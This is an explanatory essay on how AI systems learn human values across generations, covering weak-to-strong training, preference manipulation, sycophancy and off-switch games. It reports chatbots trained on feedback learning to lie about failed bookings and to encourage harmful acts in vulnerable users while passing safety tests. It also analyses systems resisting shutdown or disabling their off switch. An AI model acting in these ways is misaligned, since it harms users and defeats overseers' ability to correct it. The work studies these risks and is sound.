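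If a supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, students recovered roughly half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded them for staying confident in their own answers where they disagreed with the supervisor. But on the task closest to value learning, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, plain training recovered only about a tenth.

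A student tends to copy errors that follow a pattern it can learn, like Ruth's tired late-afternoon answers, and to correct errors that don't. Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of Ruth's meetings correctly. If the other 20% are random slips, a student that already has a good idea of what suits her can be right every time while matching only 80% of the labels. If the supervisor's errors are instead on every meeting that involves travel, a student that learns this pattern can match all the labels and be wrong about 20% of the meetings.

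Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur turned this into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Write $f$ for the truth, $w$ for the supervisor's labels and $s$ for the student's answers. The student picks, from the answers it is able to learn, those closest to the labels. If the truth is among the answers it can learn, and so is any blend of two learnable answers, then on average

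$$(s-f)^2 \;\le\; (w-f)^2 - (s-w)^2.$$

After training, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08. If the student is flexible enough to reproduce every label the supervisor gives, the disagreement is zero, and under the theorem its error could be as high as the supervisor's.

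So the student is protected by its inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes, and it can lose that protection as it becomes more capable. Burns and colleagues warned that their experiments may make the method look better than it is in this respect, because GPT-2's mistakes are odd and hard to imitate, whereas a model trained on internet text may easily reproduce human mistakes. The mistakes of AI supervisors could also become easier to reproduce. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' errors grow more alike as the models get more capable, and that students gain more from supervisors that differ from them.

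### Whether the errors grow

Wentworth's worry about the long run was that small errors may grow as systems design their successors. A simple model, which is not his, shows what this depends on. Let $e_n$ be the error in generation $n$, $a$ the fraction of it that reaches the next generation, and $b$ the new error that each round of training adds:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b.$$

With $b = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, the error never exceeds 2, however many generations follow. With $a = 1$ it reaches 10 after ten generations, and with $a = 1.5$ it reaches about 113. New errors that point in random directions would partly cancel, so the model overestimates how much they add up.

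For the hidden transfer in ordinary task answers, $a$, the share of error that each generation passes to the next, appears to be below 1. It was under 0.1 for survey opinions and between 0.75 and 0.88 for the strongest harm-avoidance results. Even at 0.88, the error would level off at about eight times what each generation adds. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from single generations and from teachers that researchers had deliberately made to differ.

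Training can instead amplify an imbalance that is openly present in the data. When 60% of the answers in Liu and colleagues' training data were the usual Democratic ones, a model trained on them sided with Democrats 72% of the time. Its lean away from an even split more than doubled, from 10 points to 22. If the next developer trained on that model's opinions, the lean could grow again until the new model sided with Democrats almost every time. The amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but the original lean remained.

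The same experiments give the best evidence that correction can work. Liu and colleagues again fine-tuned eleven models whose leans ranged from one extreme to the other. Supervised training on a roughly balanced set of answers brought every model back to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left the old leans nearly intact, so the training method mattered as well as the data. Askin and colleagues found that training a harmful model on well-behaved examples from almost any kind of task returned its behavior to nearly normal, as did training it with a well-behaved teacher.

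Paul Christiano made a more ambitious argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). He argued that if a system wants people to be able to correct it, it has a reason to help them find its faults and to build successors that are easier to correct than it is. If the first system is close enough to this, the systems' own efforts bring $a$ below 1. The argument assumes that the wish to be corrected also passes on well, which none of these experiments measured.

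Correction also needs someone who can recognise the error. The researchers who rebalanced their models could use survey results to find the middle, but nobody has a comparable reference for Ruth's values, and a first system that checks its successor is likely to overlook the faults they share. New judgements from Ruth would bring each successor back towards what she wants, unless years of its predecessors' proposals have already changed what she asks for.

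## When an AI system changes the people it learns from

Suppose in January Ruth accepts 20% of the nine o'clock meetings her assistant proposes. The assistant keeps proposing them, and by December she accepts 80%. A developer who trains a successor on December's answers will get a system that proposes even more of them. Ruth's answers to those proposals then become training data for the next version. Each version gets a better acceptance rate than the last, which looks to the developer like steady improvement.

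Whether it is depends on what changed in Ruth, and the same 80% could come from three different changes.

Her choices may have changed while her values stayed the same. She may still want to take her children to school, but have hired a childminder because the assistant filled so many of her mornings. In that case, she would gladly take eleven o'clock if the successor offered it again, so the developer can find this mistake by varying the times it offers.

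Her values may have changed. Perhaps she has come to love the office at nine, when nobody else is in, and wouldn't go back. Offering her eleven o'clock won't reveal a mistake, and there may not be one. It is still unclear whether the assistant should have changed her values.

The assistant may instead have changed the user's ability to judge whether she is getting what she wants. Every month it sends her a summary that praises her calendar, and she has stopped checking the calendar herself. She wants time with her children as much as ever and wrongly believes she is getting it. This is the hardest change to detect, because her clicks, ratings and answer to a direct question will all be favourable. The developer would need evidence from outside the record, such as the hours she spends at home.

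### A reward function that the system can change

The formula for noisy choices assumes that one fixed reward function underlies all of a person's choices. A developer who fits it to Ruth's choices from the whole year will get a blend of her values in January and December, which may not fit her in either month.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system in situation $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a new situation and receives a reward. They add a *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action now helps to determine the person's next cognitive state as well as the next situation:

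$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so Ruth can score the same meeting differently in December than in January. Hiring the childminder changes $s$, while coming to love the quiet office and coming to trust the monthly summary both change $\theta$. The model does not distinguish between these last two kinds of change, although a developer would want to respond to them differently.

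In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest total reward. When the system can change a person's cognitive state $\theta$, the developer must first decide which $\theta$ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, Bob starts out not believing in conspiracy theories and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state. For this illustration, doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system runs for ten steps.

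| Whose preferences score each step | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$ | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | $10 \times (-100) = -1{,}000$ | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ | 0 |

The system gets more reward by making Bob easier to please, unless it is scored by his starting preferences. If it is scored by his preferences at each moment, the gain from influencing him equals the initial loss after two steps and exceeds it from the third. A larger initial loss only delays this. If showing the first conspiracy theory lost 10,000 points instead of 100, the system would still come out ahead from the 102nd step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the person has two cognitive states, actions have predictable results, and the change cannot be reversed. If the person's average reward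 after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have a reason to cause the change.

### The case against each set of preferences

Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment lets an AI system offset an early objection with later approval that the system itself caused, as happens with Bob. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use roughly this method when they count clicks as they happen. The method seems fair because the person with those preferences is the one who lives through the moment.

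People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to let their final preferences decide, but doing so ignores everything they objected to along the way. In Bob's case, the system gains by influencing him even if it acts only once, because he is already a believer when he gives his score. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar to optimizing for final preferences, since people compare answers after reading them. People may then prefer an answer because it has persuaded them that it is good.

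Using people's starting preferences, as Hibbard's acting agent did, protects Bob only if the record begins before anyone has influenced him. If he is already a believer when the developer fits the reward model, the system will keep him a believer and draw him back in if he loses interest. Collecting new data from time to time may not help, because Bob, as a believer, will ask for more of the same.

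Serving a person's starting preferences can even lead a system to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. Once he becomes one, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

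We cannot tell from the numbers alone which of Bob's preferences should count. His first preferences may seem obviously right when the system offers conspiracy theories, but suppose it offers an exercise class instead. Bob dreads the first session and rates it at −100, then finds that he enjoys exercise and rates each later one at +100. The table is the same as before, but now most people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse people's judgment in this way without altering the mathematics.

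The two stories differ in how Bob's mind changes, which the formal model can barely represent. Its reward functions score what the system does, but don't directly score how a person's preferences change. Ruth might be happy for an assistant to argue her into early meetings but furious if it wore her down, even if she ended up with the same calendar and liked it just as much. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people express such preferences about being influenced. That seems the most promising way to tell the exercise class from the conspiracy theories, though someone would still have to ask Bob both before and after the change.

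### Limiting influence

If nobody can say which preferences should count, a designer might try to stop the system from influencing people at all. One way is to have it consider only the next step, so that it can't plan to benefit later from changing someone. This would stop the system from converting Bob if each outcome were scored by his preferences at the time. But a shorter horizon also creates other reasons to influence people. Clickbait raises a user's enjoyment now and lowers her trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further can take the lost trust into account.

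A designer could also score each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This allows for ordinary growing up and changing one's mind. But it gives the system no credit for helping people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor. The designer would also have to estimate how Ruth would have changed without the assistant. A developer could withhold the assistant from some randomly chosen users and follow them, but that would show how people like Ruth change on average, and she might have changed differently.

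Carroll and colleagues' own proposal does not forbid influence. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as $\theta$ scores it and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be made better for one state without making it worse for another. An assistant that taught Ruth to type faster would probably pass, since neither January's Ruth nor December's would mind.

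A rule that gives every possible self a veto allows only doing nothing in Bob's case, because the Bob who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories scores every one of them at −100. It also blocks the exercise class, where the numbers are the same. Such a rule will block most of the changes people are later grateful for, along with the ones they would have been right to fear. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

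This work is entirely theoretical, with no human data and no trained system. It also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and exactly how the system's actions change them. That assumption makes the negative result stronger, because the designer would still have to choose between earlier and later preferences even if every inference problem were solved.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

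In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit users who reward it for harmful behaviour. Over several rounds, they trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The original model had safety training and behaved well in almost all cases, but within a few rounds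 of training it was encouraging these users.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to identify these users from cues in their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up to 30% of sensible replies and 90% of encouraging ones, while all other users give one to 70% and 10%. A system that gives everyone sensible replies gets a thumbs-up $0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 0.7 = 69.2\%$ of the time. Encouraging everyone lowers the rate to 11.6%, but encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it to 70.4%. A developer would see approval rise by about one percentage point, and the other 98% of users would notice no change.

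Standard tests didn't detect much either. Even when all the users rewarded harmful replies, training often left the chatbot's scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users rewarded them, the differences disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and still steered users away from booking, which is harder to catch than lying.

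Most of these results show a system finding people who already reward bad behaviour. Only one setting comes close to the loop in Ruth's office. Its simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and the simulation didn't include any later harm from smoking. The experiments are good evidence that training will produce such a strategy if users reward it, but they can't show how many real users would. The models also date from 2024, though the researchers found the same pattern in several other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

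### What flattery does to real people

The best evidence about real people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, took the user's side in 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every post they chose, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

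They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to approve or to disapprove. The approving version took the user's side about as often as commercial models did. Afterwards participants rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

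| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right, approving reply compared with disapproving | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, when people discussed their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

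Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted the approving source more and were about 13% more willing to come back to it. Their ratings would therefore have taught a successor to give the replies that made people less ready to mend a quarrel. Nobody trained a successor on these ratings, but developers do train models on similar ones, and the GPT-4o update shows that this can make a model more sycophantic.

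Of the three changes, this looks like a change in judgement. Nothing suggests that participants stopped caring about treating people fairly, but their view of whether they had done so changed. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Some participants described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "honest". Someone who asks for an outside opinion and hears her own repeated will probably report that she received good advice. Asking her later whether the chatbot helped would therefore not reveal the problem.

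Two features of the design limit the conclusion. The study had no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap could come from the disapproving replies making people more contrite than they would have been alone. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. The experiments don't include that comparison, though they do show that the choice between the two chatbots matters. The quarrels in the live chat were also fairly minor and deliberately ambiguous so that people's views could change, as Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint explains. The effect might be smaller for settled opinions and larger after a year of conversations.

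The first two experiments also tested two possible remedies. Replacing a warm, human tone with a neutral, machine-like one did not significantly reduce the effect on people's judgement. Telling people that an AI system had written the reply made them trust it less and rate it lower than when they thought a person had written it, but did not significantly reduce the effect either. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing models for sycophancy before release, training them for long-term outcomes and teaching users about the problem, but they didn't test whether any of these works.

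Time spent with a chatbot is no safer a training signal than ratings. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that when chatbots endorsed users' delusions, the conversations tended to continue. A successor trained to keep people talking could learn from those conversations. Weaker evidence suggests that agreeable systems also affect how people study. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* (2026) found that students who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic regulated their own learning less, depended on the tutor more and had less autonomy. These are only associations, and they may arise because dependent students ask for agreement more often.

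### Many people and one model

A company's chatbot learns from millions of users and talks to all of them, so a change in one person's opinion can reach others through the model. In laboratory experiments with human participants, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that repeated exchanges with AI systems can amplify people's biases, according to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

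Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop leads whole populations to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement. People tell the system what they believe, it combines their beliefs, and they treat its answer as independent evidence. Because that answer partly consists of their own earlier opinions, everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

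Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the system gives to each person's stated confidence and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the system's. One unit of confidence in the system adds $\lambda_2$ to each of $N-1$ people, and each of them returns a fraction $\lambda_1$ of it. A round trip therefore multiplies the unit by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if

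$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1,$$

and is certain not to if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the echo fades. With both at 0.2 it is 4, so the echo quadruples on each round trip and soon drowns out any new measurement.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it shows only that the group will settle on something other than the exact truth, not how far off it will be. If 100 people start with honest and independent measurements, their early average may be nearly right, and locking it in would do little harm. The danger is greater when the early opinions share a bias. People also tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so a large $N$ doesn't guarantee a large product. For Ruth alone with her own assistant, $N-1$ is 1, and the loop runs away only if at least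 one of them gives the other's opinion more weight than their own evidence. An assistant whose only source is Ruth could easily give her opinion that much weight, and how far she defers to the assistant would then matter a great deal.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on a disputed topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model simulated an authority that summarized all their opinions, and the simulated people consulted this summary before updating their views. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But the researchers had instructed the simulated people to trust the authority, and real people can be much more stubborn.

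Their data from real users are harder to interpret. The data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as would be expected if retraining created a feedback loop. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures suggested less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant.

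Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Even if the updates caused them, people may have chosen to use the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks without changing their views or values, and messages alone can't rule this out.

They tested no remedy, and they note that current training methods treat human feedback as something the system can't influence. They would like AI companies to run longer randomised experiments on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others. If such an experiment also asked people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome, a developer could compare those answers with their later approval.

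## Training a successor to stay uncertain about human values

Many failures of learned values begin when a developer fits a reward to people's behaviour and the successor pursues it as if it were certain to be right. The developer could instead train the successor to treat that reward as evidence about what people want, and to keep considering other explanations of their behaviour.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an early design of this kind. According to *Value learning*, LessWrong's summary of the idea, he argued against simply rewarding an agent, because the reward can diverge from what its designers value. He would give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, which are rules for scoring whole histories. Each would have a probability that depends on the agent's interaction history. In simplified notation, the agent chooses

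$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\,U(h').$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened, $h'$ is a complete history that might follow action $a$, and $U$ is one of the utility functions. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weights each utility function by the probability it would have if $h'$ occurred.

Suppose Ruth's successor thinks there is a 60% chance that she refuses mornings because of her children and a 40% chance that she just dislikes mornings. An evening call to Singapore is worth −10 to her in the first case and 5 in the second, while an email is worth 2 in both. The call is worth $0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times 5 = -4$ on average, so the email is better. But the successor could ask her for the reason, which takes time worth 0.5 to her, and then choose the email if it is her children and the call if she just dislikes mornings. Asking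 is worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 5 - 0.5 = 2.7$ on average, which is more than the email's 2, so the successor asks.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent with no way to learn more behaves exactly as if it had one fixed reward, the average of all the rewards it considers possible. Uncertainty about human values therefore changes what a successor does only if it can learn more or its designers make it cautious.

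Dewey's formula also requires the designer to write the rule for $P(U \mid h')$, and a bad rule gives the agent a reason to manipulate what it is taught. Suppose the successor waits until late on Friday and asks, "You don't mind evenings, do you?" There is a 90% chance that Ruth will say she doesn't. If the successor believes her, this question is worth $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2 - 0.5 = 4.2$, which is more than the honest question is worth. Armstrong's condition, that no action may change the average probability of any set of values, rules out such manipulation. A successor that understood leading questions would meet the condition because it would discount her answer.

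### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward is evidence about what its developer wants only in the situations the developer had in mind when writing or fitting it. For example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for getting there quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. The robot then drives straight into lava, which Alice hadn't thought about.

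They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour where she tests it:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big).$$

The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for each kind of terrain, the weights she intends are $w^*$, and $\tilde M$ is the test environment. $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

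The test environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and the intended weight on lava does not affect the calculation. Alice's reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about that weight, and the robot still considers the same range of values for it as at the start.

Suppose the robot gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour takes eight steps over dirt. If lava doesn't affect the score, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 2. But if the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5, the direct route could score −4, 6 or 16. The average is still 6, so a robot that maximises its average score drives through the lava. A robot that judges each route by its worst case compares −4 with 2 and takes the detour.

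Ruth's evening calls, like the lava, are missing from the training data. Her reward model will still score a call at seven in the evening, but nothing in her old log supports that score. A successor that accounted for this would look for another option.

The same reasoning helps when two signs of success stop matching. In another of the tests, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during design, but lava later registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked just as well where she tested it. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. In her old office, Ruth attended nearly every meeting she accepted, so a reward for acceptances and a reward for attendance fit the log equally well. A cautious successor would look for meetings that score well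 on both.

In these simulations, the cautious robot crossed lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also learned to avoid lava from only 50 raw sensor readings, without a lava detector. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because it had to find a simple reward that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels and work out how uncertain to be about that reward. No human designers took part, and the rewards were simple weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot starts with some belief in a reward close to the true one.

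A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Ensembles of reward models have the same drawback when the developer judges each answer by the lowest score any model gives it. The designer must also choose what the robot compares its options with. If staying still counts as exactly zero under every possible reward, the robot will stay still whenever moving scores below zero under one plausible reward. In the experiments, the best comparison was with the robot's typical behaviour in the design environment, but the researchers expect the right choice to vary. They thought that the key to improving on caution alone would be asking the designer follow-up questions.

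### When a system accepts being stopped

In an *assistance game*, also called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, asking questions is part of the problem the system has to solve. A person and a system act in the same environment and share a reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the situation and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the system's actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what she wants. The system has to work it out from what she does, much as Russell's three principles require.

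The system's success depends on $\theta$ and not on the person's ratings, so in theory it gains nothing by fooling her. It may also have a reason to let her switch it off. In the off-switch game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose Ruth's assistant plans to cancel her Friday meetings to give her a free day. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and Ruth stops the plan only when it is bad, she avoids the expected loss of 6, so waiting is worth 7 on average.

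Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $U$ is the plan's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows it.

The result depends on Ruth's decision carrying information about whether the plan is good. A robot has no reason to let lightning switch it off, because lightning is as likely to strike when the plan is good as when it is bad. If Ruth makes the wrong decision a fraction $p$ of the time, waiting is worth $7 - 13p$, and the assistant does better to wait as long as $p$ is below about 46%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would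 be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has fairly accurate information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan when it gets slightly better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait if it is uncertain and her decisions closely follow the plan's value, and less willing if it already has a strong view and expects her to overrule it.

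In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to choose a plan worth proposing, and the loss was larger when it had more plans to choose from. The basic game also has no penalty for waiting. In Ruth's case, waiting gains 6 points if she never makes a mistake, so the assistant should interrupt her only if the interruption loses fewer than 6 points.

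The result changes again when the assistant knows things Ruth doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that, in this case, an AI system helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose half the assistant's plans are certain to be worth 10, and it can identify them from emails Ruth hasn't read. The rest are worth 10 or −20 with equal probability, depending on something only she knows. She can't tell the two kinds of plan apart. If the assistant always waits for her approval, she stops every plan when her information is unfavorable, because a plan is then worth $(10 - 20)/2 = -5$ on average. The average result across all plans is 5. If the assistant carries out the safe plans without waiting and submits only the others, the average rises to 7.5.

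This policy is best for Ruth if the assistant is right about its emails, but she can't check whether it is. In this example, telling her "this one is safe" would work as well as bypassing her. In general, though, the paper finds that allowing limited communication can make the system defer less.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that people may have no ranking between some options. Ruth, for example, may not be able to compare a large contract with a year of evenings at home. A system that assumes she has an exact exchange rate between them will eventually settle on one and stop asking her, even though she never gave one.

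### Being uncertain about the wrong things

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can remove a system's incentive to accept correction, even if the system is still uncertain. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the system values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$.

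The faulty system assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever $\theta$ is. The person's orders make no difference, because they can only give it information about $\theta$. In the 5% of cases where $\theta$ is really 1, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 points to the average. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be $0.95 \times 2 - 2.5 = -0.6$.

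Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system can choose whether to obey it, because the system will ignore the instruction to shut down for the same reason. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This has an expected value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. But a faulty system will avoid the place where it would receive the order if it can.

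Programmers could try to make shutdown attractive. If they offer a large reward for it, even a system with no faults shuts down. If they compensate the system for exactly what it would lose, its behaviour depends on small incentives. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, and avoids the switch if, for example, it can find a use for the switch's parts.

Carey's worked cases all use the sign error, but he says small changes to them would produce the same problems from a wrong prior (the probabilities the system starts with). A wrong assumption about how people choose can cause similar problems. In an example from *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an AI system is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the system may decide that she is biased against admitting how plain her tastes are. If she protests, it then treats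 the protest as more evidence of the bias.

An error in the code would spoil almost any design, as defenders of assistance games can reply, but designs differ in how much has to be right. In Carey's view, an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior, reward and list of actions. He wanted a small, separate module that programmers can verify and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove. He thought such a system was feasible within the same framework but didn't design one.

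### When the system has learned all it can

Another weakness of the off-switch result, acknowledged in the original paper, is that the person's decision is the system's only source of information in the game. Suppose Ruth makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, so waiting for her is worth $7 - 13 \times 0.1 = 5.7$. If the assistant could instead disable its switch, read her old emails and judge the plan with a 5% error rate, that would be worth 6.35, so it would prefer to do that. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on what other information the system can get, as well as on whether its uncertainty is accurate.

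Researchers at MIRI have developed this into a broader objection called the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that defers because it expects to learn from people loses that reason once it has learned everything it can. If it can foresee that point, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act on its own conclusions.

Suppose that after a year with Ruth, the assistant is 99% sure that she would like the free Friday. Acting at once is worth $9.9 - 0.2 = 9.7$, and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1p$. The assistant will now wait only if she makes the wrong decision less than 2% of the time, whereas the limit used to be 46%.

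This is harmless if the assistant is right about her. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which discusses MIRI's reply to Russell's research centre, illustrates the danger with a system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because the system is unsure only about the colour, it would have a good reason to listen to people who told it the colour was wrong, but no reason to listen to people who didn't want paperclips.

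Defenders answer that the objection mixes up two situations. If the system's starting beliefs include the truth and it learns correctly, it ends up knowing what people want, and switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards. If it ends up wrong, the fault lies in its starting beliefs or its learning rule, which is the same problem Carey describes.

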